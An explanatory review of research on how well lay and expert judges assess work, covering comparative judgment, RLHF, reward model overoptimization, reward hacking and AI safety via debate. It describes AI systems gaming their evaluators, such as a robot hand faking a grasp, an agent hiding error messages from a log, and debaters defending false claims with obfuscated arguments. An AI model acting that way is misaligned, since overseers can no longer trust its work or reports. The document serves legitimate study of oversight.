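Education researchers use side-by-side judgment under the name comparative judgment, mostly with teachers or other experts as judges. Jones and Alcock (2013), in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, unusually had experts, students and complete novices judge the same work. First-year mathematics students at a British university had 15 minutes to write a page explaining how limits, continuity and partial derivatives apply to an unusual function. Judges then compared pairs of answers, without marking criteria, and decided which student had shown the better conceptual understanding.

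The experts were 11 lecturers and 9 mathematics postgraduates. Jones and Alcock excluded one of them for rushing. The students who had taken the test also judged the answers, making about 20 comparisons each. The 9 novices were social science postgraduates who had never studied calculus and could not have attempted the question. Jones and Alcock used each group's choices to rank 168 answers.

When Jones and Alcock split the experts into two groups, the groups' scores for the answers correlated at 0.86. The correlation with the experts' scores was 0.77 for the students and 0.64 for the novices. Jones and Alcock had expected the novices to do badly, and included them to see how well someone could judge the answers from neatness and layout alone.

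The students' result is encouraging, although they were not really lay judges because they had attended lectures on the material. One of them complained that at least half the answers they had read wrongly called the function continuous everywhere, and that the people who believed this were now marking everyone else. That would be a systematic error, and it evidently did not ruin the ranking. (The software also showed students their own answers in 29 comparisons. They preferred their own every time.)

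The novices are the real test of the view, and it is unclear how they managed 0.64. In interviews, they justified their choices by presentation alone, while the experts also talked about the mathematics. Jones and Alcock used the size of each scanned file as a crude measure of how much a student had written. File size correlated at 0.45 with both the experts' ranking and the novices'. Longer answers therefore tended to be better, so a novice who favored them would often have been right.

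Length probably doesn't fully explain the agreement between the experts' and novices' rankings. If the rankings were related only through file size, they would correlate at only about 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.2. File size is a poor measure of length, so length's true contribution could be larger. Other visible features, such as neat diagrams or an orderly argument, may explain the rest, or the novices may have followed more of the reasoning than they could explain. It is hard to conclude more from nine novices and one exam question.

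At the University of Edinburgh, physics and veterinary students compared each other's assignments, and *Ask, Answer, Assess* found a moderate to strong correlation between the resulting rankings and staff marks. These students were also judging their own subject, so Jones and Alcock's novices remain better evidence of what lay people can do.

### Training behavior from short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that choices by non-experts could be used to train a machine, not just to rank existing work. Its method was the forerunner of the one OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games without giving them access to the score. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or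 two, and picked the clip that showed better behavior, usually within 5 seconds. Software fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train the robot or player while the contractors judged new clips.

The tasks had real scores that the player never saw, so the researchers could check whether lay choices had led to better play. On the simulated robots, 700 choices produced results close to those of training on the true score. The Atari games needed about 5,500 choices, and results were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the player trained on human choices beat one trained on the score, apparently because the contractors rewarded any progress toward overtaking another car, while the score rewarded only success. In Q*bert, the player trained on human choices never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to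 judge.

They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a scoring formula. The training required about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers made those choices themselves, but people don't need machine learning expertise to recognize a backflip.

This is stronger evidence for lay judgment than the mathematics exam, because the contractors were not experts and there was an independent measure of success. But the setting was about as favorable as one could design, because the contractors could easily see when a robot fell over and each clip took only two seconds to watch.

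### Lawyers compare legal work

Legal memos are much harder to judge at a glance. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comparison still works for them, using 51 practicing lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience as judges. The study can therefore show whether comparing is better than scoring, but not whether lay people can do either.

The researchers needed work of known quality, and they couldn't judge quality by case outcomes because a good brief can lose on bad facts. Instead, they had Claude Opus 4.6 do 30 legal tasks at three levels, asking it for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. On some tasks, a lawyer compared the three outputs in pairs. On others, the lawyer scored each output using a rubric, written by legal experts for that task, that listed points to award or deduct.

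| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| How often one judgment (or pair of scores) favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the judgments on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The gap between 66.9% and 0.908 shows the effect of pooling. On each task, about 17 lawyers compared outputs from each pair of levels. If 17 independent judges are each right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. The lawyers' pooled comparisons put two levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels. Pooling helped the rubrics much less, partly because both outputs received the same number of points on about three quarters of the individual criteria. Yang and colleagues note that more scoring would not help if the rubric's points don't reflect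 the differences the instructions created.

Lawyers with 4 to 7 years in practice chose the higher-level output 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. This could mean that comparing outputs does not depend on long experience, which would support using lay judges. However, the "right" answer here is whatever Claude produced when told to be excellent, so senior lawyers may have chosen it less often because they have a different idea of excellence. They may also have been less impressed by length.

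The main difficulty in interpreting the study is that the higher-level output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. "Excellent" outputs were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones. The lawyers did not just pick the longer document, or they would have scored 99.3% instead of 66.9%. A bigger difference in length did not reliably make them more likely to prefer the longer output either, but they could still have leaned toward longer outputs.

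Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons with the same excellent output but a new version of the weaker one. Claude rewrote the weaker output to be longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. For example, a 1,000-word output paired with a 1,500-word one would grow to about 2,000 words. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent output 70.3% of the time. Now they chose it 43.7% of the time, so most choices went to the output that was supposed to be worse.

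A simple model divides the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that does not, Q. It assumes that reversing the lengths reverses L and leaves Q alone:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94%.

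This result does not show that two thirds of the lawyers' preference was bias, because L includes credit for useful analysis that made an output longer. The excellent outputs were longer partly because they covered more exceptions and examined the wording more closely, which is what a client pays for. Claude also wrote the rewritten outputs afresh rather than padding the originals, and may have used the extra room to say something useful, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer them. To isolate bias, an experimenter would have to vary length while keeping the substance the same. Still, the result raises doubts about the view that comparison reveals quality, because it leaves open how much of comparison's advantage over rubrics came from judges noticing better work and how much from their noticing longer work.

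### Mathematicians judge wordiness

Other expert readers have distinguished length from quality. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) compared mathematical proofs by different AI models. Most of the judging was automated, but the researchers checked it against the judgments of four people: three of the authors and one outsider with experience at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. These four saw two correct proofs of the same result and said which was wordier, more elegant, more insightful, harder to follow and heavier on calculation.

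The annotators' verdicts on wordiness often didn't match the word count. A rule that calls the shorter proof more concise, and calls a tie when the lengths are similar, matched their verdicts only 42% of the time. For one problem about stickers on a die, the two proofs were within 60 words of each other, yet two annotators independently named the same one as wordier. It spelled out routine arithmetic step by step, while the other put more into each sentence. But the annotators agreed with each other less on wordiness than on any other quality (58%, with half credit when only one of them called a tie), so some of the mismatch with the word count is probably noise.

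These verdicts were about wordiness rather than overall quality, so length may still have influenced which proof people liked. A comparison of two proofs about rooks on a chessboard gives better evidence on that question. Both annotators called the longer proof wordier, but also more elegant and more insightful, because it rested on two clean claims where the shorter one needed a lot of bookkeeping. They could see a fault in a proof and still prefer it for other reasons. A lay reader, though, might not be able to tell the clean claims from the bookkeeping.

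Petrov and colleagues also have some evidence that comparing proofs is more reliable than scoring them. They first asked the annotators to rate each proof from 0 to 5, but gave up because the ratings were too noisy. Their automated judge agreed with the human verdicts on difficulty and calculation 82% to 85% of the time when it compared proofs, but only about 66% when it scored them one by one.

### What the case depends on

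Lay comparison works only when the difference that matters is visible in the items, as it was in the robot clips but not in Q*bert. Legal work often falls in between, because a memo can read well and still misreport the contract it describes. Petrov and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only proofs that had already passed a check for correctness. When they dropped the check, weaker models rose in the automated rankings, because a wrong proof can be short and simple at the points where a correct one needs more argument.

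Judges also need time to examine the outputs. The lawyers chose the higher-level output 71% of the time in the slower half of their evaluations and 65% in the faster half, though this may be because the slower lawyers were more careful in general. Some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, and the instructions did not require the lawyers to read them in full. An annotator who judges a pair every minute or two has little chance of finding an error that can be found only by checking the source document.

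Judges who can't see a difference in quality, or don't have time to look for it, can still choose well if surface features correlate with quality. Jones and Alcock's novices seem to have relied heavily on this correlation. It held because students who understood the function generally wrote more about it, and because none of them was writing to impress the novices. Reversing the lengths of the legal outputs broke the link between length and quality, and the lawyers no longer preferred the better work. Training a model on people's choices can also break the link, since the model may learn to write longer answers whether or not the extra length adds anything.

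## The view that training on lay choices rewards appearance

If the students in Jones and Alcock's exam had known that people who didn't know calculus would rank their answers, some would have written more and drawn neater diagrams, and the novices' ranking would probably have agreed less with the experts'. RLHF creates a similar incentive for a language model, because it keeps adjusting the model to produce whatever scores well. On this view, how well lay judges assess ordinary work is weak evidence of how well they will assess work selected to win their approval.

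### Selection changes what a high score means

Selection weakens a score even when nobody trains anything. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, and that quality and error vary equally. Across ordinary answers, score and quality then correlate at 0.71, a little better than Jones and Alcock's novices managed. But an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better, because luck supplied the other point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error:

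expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

This is disappointing but harmless, since the best-scoring answer still has the highest expected quality. Quality falls as the score rises only if something else goes wrong. One possibility is that the search reaches answers unlike those for which the judge's habits work. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping. Another possibility is that improving an answer's appearance takes effort away from improving its quality.

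Training on lay choices can reward appearance even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If a confident answer with the wrong tax deadline scores higher than a hedged answer with the right one, training makes confident answers more common, whether or not the model represents the judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that training often rewards appearance because extra words and deferential formatting are easier to produce than better reasoning.

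### A toy model of the trade-off

A small calculation shows how this competition works. Let q be an answer's quality, s its appearance, and w the weight the judge gives to appearance:

score = q + ws
limit on effort: q²/a + s²/b = 1

Here a and b set how much quality and appearance a given effort buys. Take a = 1, b = 4 and w = 0.5, so that appearance is cheap and the judge cares about it half as much as about quality. A model that spends everything on quality reaches q = 1 and scores 1. The highest possible score comes from

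q = a / √(a + w²b), s = wb / √(a + w²b)

which gives q = 0.71, s = 1.41 and a score of 1.41. The score has risen by 41% and quality has fallen by 29%. If the judge saw the two answers side by side, the Bradley-Terry formula would have the judge pick the worse one 60% of the time.

Harder tasks correspond to a smaller a, since the same effort buys less quality:

| a | Best possible quality | Share of effort spent on quality | Quality produced | Appearance produced | Score |
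|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 20% | 0.22 | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.04 | 1.96 | 1.02 |

From the top row to the bottom, the best possible quality falls by a factor of 5 and the quality produced by a factor of 18. The score drops by only 28%, so a developer who watched only the score would think the model was doing fairly well on the hard tasks.

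This is a toy model with invented numbers. It assumes that appearance has no value in itself, that effort is fixed, that training finds the exact maximum, and that the judge's weight on appearance never changes, though real judges may get tired of padding. The comparison also starts from a model that already puts all its effort into quality, and real models don't start there. A model that starts at q = 0.3 and s = 0.3 uses only about a tenth of its available effort, and training would raise both values, bringing quality to 0.71. So training on lay choices can improve a model a great deal and still leave it worse than it could have been.

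Similarly, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding employees for measurable tasks may worsen their work on tasks that are hard to measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this result to AI. A self-driving car's designer can easily reward a fast and legal arrival, but not consideration for other drivers. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove more generally that an optimized agent underinvests in every aspect of quality that the evaluation leaves out. They conclude that reward hacking is structural rather than a bug to fix. However, the proof compares the agent with an ideal allocation of effort, and the loss can be tiny. In the toy model's first row, a judge with w = 0.1 would still get 98% of the best possible quality.

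### The robot hand

The usual example comes from the same project as the backflipping robot. People judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand learned to hover in the camera's line of sight, where it looked as if it had hold of the object without touching it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

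OpenAI gives no figures for how often this happened, but the anecdote illustrates the point about intent well, since nobody would credit that robot with a plan to fool anyone. It also suggests that the problem isn't confined to lay judges. A roboticist watching from the same angle would have had the same trouble, and a better view helped.

### How the reward curve bends

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimization continues. Paying people to judge every stage would have been too expensive, so they instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

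They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, has the model write n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely two models are to give each possible answer. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

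best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly they erode. The small reward model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The peak is where the formula's slope is zero. For best-of-n, that is half the distance at which the whole gain has disappeared, and for reinforcement learning it is about 37% of that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

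The models are now old, but researchers still build on these curves. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy drifting toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem.

The experiment measured how far a reward model strays from the judge it imitates, so it can't show whether human judges were rewarding the wrong things. It treated the gold model as the truth, although that model is itself a prediction of what InstructGPT's contractors would choose. If the contractors favored padding, the gold model presumably inherited that preference, and padding would have counted as improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

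*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found a similar curve with real people. Researchers optimized summarizers to different degrees against one reward model, then asked labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. The labelers could still recognize the bad summaries, so asking people again would expose the problem. Answers that fool people too are more worrying, and measuring that takes experiments that check people's verdicts against known right answers.

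### Judges who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an evaluator who sees a log or a camera view instead of everything the AI did. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers whichever option seems better given that belief. The paper proves that the training software finds the policy that looks best to the evaluator, because it treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything.

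To compare looks with reality, Lang and colleagues define overestimation as the average amount by which behavior looks better than it is, and underestimation as the average amount by which it looks worse. By definition,

how good it looks − how good it is = overestimation − underestimation

If the best-looking policy differs from the best policy, it looks better and is worse, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which means more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. They call the decrease in underestimation overjustification, meaning that the AI sacrifices real value to make its good work visible.

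Their example of inflation is an AI agent installing graphics software. The agent can add a short command that hides error messages, and the evaluator reads only the log. Suppose the evaluator values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and a skipped installation at 0 (these values are invented). An evaluator who thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of meaning a hidden failure and a 90% chance of meaning a skipped installation values that log at −0.6. This is higher than −5, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors. With these values, the evaluator would have to be at least 83% sure of a hidden failure before training favored showing the error.

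Suspicion also causes problems. In the other example, a successful installation prints no message by default. An evaluator who assumes that no message means the agent skipped the installation will push the agent to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the evaluator's choices, though noisy, follow their beliefs. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, so more data would not help. Expertise would not help either, unless it changed what the evaluator believed about an empty log. The theorem concerns evaluators who lack information rather than knowledge, though the two problems seem closely related. An annotator who doesn't know the tax deadline can read every word of an answer and still have to guess whether the date it gives is right.

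Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training software information about what the evaluator could see and believed. This produced the best policy in three of four small simulations, once by luck according to the researchers. It failed in the fourth, where the choices left the evaluator's values ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the evaluator would value the two cases separately. The method also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, which nobody does outside a simulation.

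### What the usual remedies leave unsolved

Developers have known about these problems for years and have several answers. One is to keep collecting choices during training, so that people judge the answers the model currently gives. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all their labels at the start, their Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of fresh labels, again with a model in place of people. Overoptimization shrank over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount remained after the fourth. New labels correct a reward model's mistakes about people's choices, but not the mistakes people keep making themselves, such as being satisfied with an empty log.

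Another answer is to limit how far the policy can move, as InstructGPT's drift penalty did. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like stopping early. It ended the climb sooner but gave no better answers at a given distance, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. The developer still has to know where to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a guide based on the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

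√min(ln M, K)

The limit should grow with √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so extra data soon adds very little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only about 40%. The experiments fitted this curve closely, although ln M fitted about as well in several of them. A 70-billion-parameter model made the judgments in place of people, so the rule, like Gao and colleagues' curves, assumes the judge is right.

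Limiting how far a policy can move from its starting point can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the result depends on how common extreme scoring errors are. If they are rare enough, and errors are unrelated to quality, true quality keeps growing as the limit is relaxed. If extreme errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), a policy can reach any average score by occasionally producing a wildly overrated answer, while barely moving from its starting point and getting no better. Extreme errors seemed to be rare enough in the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested. But they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice, and the errors in the toy model clearly are related to it, because appearance comes at the expense of quality.

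In the summarization study, controlling for length to account for padding lowered the trained model's win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, to 65%. Length therefore explained some, but not most, of the improvement. The reward model also gave length more weight than people did. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

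Correcting for length doesn't remove the incentive, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that answers also got worse under heavy optimization with methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The length correction did not help and may have hurt. *HARVE* (2026) edited reward models to make them less sensitive to the features of hacked answers. Removing style alone helped little, but also removing features specific to each type of task raised the rate of correct preferences by about 17 points on the weak categories. Developers can control only for features someone has thought of, and further optimization can lead a policy to exploit others.

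Better judges address the problem more directly, by lowering w. In the toy model's first row, halving w to 0.25 raises quality from 0.71 to 0.89. The summarization study provides some practical evidence for this. In an earlier project, labelers had approved summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. For the new study, the researchers trained the labelers and gave them regular feedback, and the labelers came to agree with them 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. This approach works when the researchers know what a good summary is, but it is less promising for work that experts can't evaluate either. Expertise also doesn't seem to bring w down to zero, since the lawyers stopped preferring the better memo once the worse one was longer.

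The last remedy is to remove the judge and reward answers that a program can check. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on mathematics problems while testing debate as a remedy. When a weaker AI model judged the answers, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 73% and then fell. When a program checked the final answers, accuracy reached 77%. This is the clearest demonstration here of the selection argument, because the problems had known answers, though the judge being fooled was an AI model, not a person.

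A model trained on checkable rewards can also learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models took such shortcuts in tasks that use software tools. The rates ran from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on answers a program could check. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) contrasts this with 0.6% for the related model DeepSeek-V3, but treats the gap as only suggestive because it comes from one model family and one set of tasks.

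The bigger limitation is that many tasks have no answer to check. Kenton and colleagues mention summarizing long documents, open-ended research and weighing competing values. Good work on such tasks is hard to recognize and takes a lot of effort, so in the toy model these tasks have a low *a* and a high *w*.

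## The view that lay judges can decide well when experts argue before them

When no program can check an answer, a lay judge often can't either. Debate, a method proposed for such tasks, gives the judge a second adviser who is as capable as the first and gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. Trials rely on a similar idea, since jurors who could never investigate a fraud themselves may still be able to follow a cross-examination.

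*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two players see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which player gave the most true and useful information, and that player wins while the other loses. Both players can be copies of one AI model trained to win. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. Unlike opposing lawyers, the players choose which answer to defend, and both may defend the same one.

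The proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep every later statement consistent with the first lie, while an honest opponent needs to find only one contradiction. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the players can see a photograph of a cat and the judge can't. Alice says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims the animal is a dog, says that spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie to support that one. Each player may reveal one pixel, which lets the judge check a spot where they disagree.

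### One line instead of a whole argument

Counting primes shows how a debate can reduce a large claim to one a judge can check. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 7, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a false one to challenge. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

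| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for its two halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up at each step and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about the first million numbers takes about 20 steps. If Alice had said 6 and stayed honest, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

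*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dispute over a large change to a program. Bob says one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob objects to a step that calls a library, a package of ready-made code. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

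Judges can feel sure too early in such exchanges. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali seems more appealing because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob then replies that an expedited passport service takes two weeks. The debate should therefore continue until a player has no answer left, even if the judge has already made up their mind.

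### What perfect players could achieve

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square.

What this judge can decide depends on who is helping. Alone, it can answer only the questions it can solve itself. If one adviser proposes solutions, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than filling one in. With an opponent, Alice can guarantee a win only if

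there is an argument x such that, for every reply y, the judge still accepts x

Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Examples include counting the primes up to a very large number and finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than the class of problems with easily checked solutions, but nobody has proved it.

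The judge may need very little time. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one player writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single alleged error. If the computation has a million simple steps, the judge reads 20 bits to locate the alleged error and 3 more to check it.

These results assume that both players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The PSPACE result also lets the theorist choose a different judge for each problem. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

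A person may struggle to judge even a single step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to one inference full of terms the judge has never seen. If both players accept the premises, the judge might still see that the conclusion follows, just as someone can follow a syllogism about imaginary animals. They expect readers to be uneasy about this, and they leave open whether people can judge such steps reliably.

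### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could catch Alice's false count because he could count the primes in each half. When the players have limited computing power, the same procedure can fail to expose a lie. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, and nobody is publicly known to have found them. A fast test shows that the number is not prime. If Alice claims that it is prime, she can divide the possible factors into two ranges and say that neither contains one. Bob knows that one of those statements is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which.

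In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They doubt that the RSA example would fool a judge, but in 2020 they found more convincing cases in debates about physics questions. They had chosen judges who passed a test of critical reasoning and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges were careful but not expert. Barnes and Christiano thought a debater could construct a false argument for every physics question they were studying that they couldn't tell from an honest one.

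They also give a general method. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second counts as true, because formal logic treats "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. Alice can defend each assertion in the same way with a new statement. Ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, and neither player knows which one. A judge who checked 10 at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

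A judge may be unable to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated lie. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks is correct, one player says the argument is probably sound, and the other, Bob, says there must be a mistake somewhere. If the rules require Bob to find the mistake, his opponent can win with an obfuscated lie, but if Bob can win just by insisting that there is one, he can also defeat long honest arguments.

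Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes or would hold up despite a few. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. They noted that experts are often right to be 90% confident in something they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. A physicist may trust an approach because it has worked on hundreds of similar problems, but there is no simple way to pass that experience on to the judge in a debate.

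### Estimating the risk instead of finding the flaw

One way around the problem is to make the players write everything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes debates that an honest player can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. The drawback is that players must supply the complete argument in steps a person could judge, which for a large program means explaining every piece of the code.

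Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, still narrows the debate but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. For the final subclaim, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate. If Alice named the direction of Bob's error correctly, she earns points in proportion to its size.

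Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 10 subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error falls to 1 point, and then to 0.1. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither player can locate. An honest Alice does better against a Bob who denies the truth, because his false estimates must eventually conflict with a true one or with the human judgment. The stakes grow at each level, so this late gain outweighs her earlier losses.

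Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if the argument meets two conditions. Alice must know the answers to the subclaims, and the argument must be stable:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 studies support it. If Alice says that 66 studies do, at least 17 of those 66 would have to fail before the majority disappeared, and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If Alice says that 50 do, a single failure is enough, and ρ is 50. In a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000.

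When Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because they can't separate true from false arguments of this kind, and because they think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right. The method is therefore better suited to weighing evidence than to checking long proofs.

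Bob's side of the guarantee doesn't depend on stability, but the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. Going from 5 subclaims to 10 multiplies that factor by more than 30,000. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. AISI lists a trial of the protocol with human participants among its open research problems.

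*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the procedure for the same class of arguments. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure. If Alice is lying about the majority of studies, at least 17 of the supposed 66 are false, so a random pick finds one with probability 17/66, or 26%. With ρ at 4 and three levels of subclaims, Bob catches a lie in at least one of every 64 debates on average. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch the lie about 99% of the time.

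This version works for each individual question, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer human judgments if it can only ask people questions and can't inspect how they decide. An argument that is too sensitive for this protocol is therefore likely to need many human judgments under any other protocol that treats people the same way.

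### When the judge is wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the person answers the final small question correctly. But people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe (belief bias). If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may not be able to change the judge's mind. Players that search hard for winning moves can also find a judge's blind spots. Irving and colleagues tested debate with a simple image classifier as the judge, which saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier's ordinary errors were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

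Irving has described debate as a faster way to carry out a huge computation in which people would answer every small question. The speed doesn't help if those people share biases that would make the full computation give unsafe answers.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving models the judge as an oracle, a source that answers any question put to it. The oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. The proposed defense lets one debater, Bob, overrule the oracle on up to the same fraction of all possible questions, or 1 in 100 if ε is 1%. A case that rests on one human judgment then fails, because Bob can overrule that judgment. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

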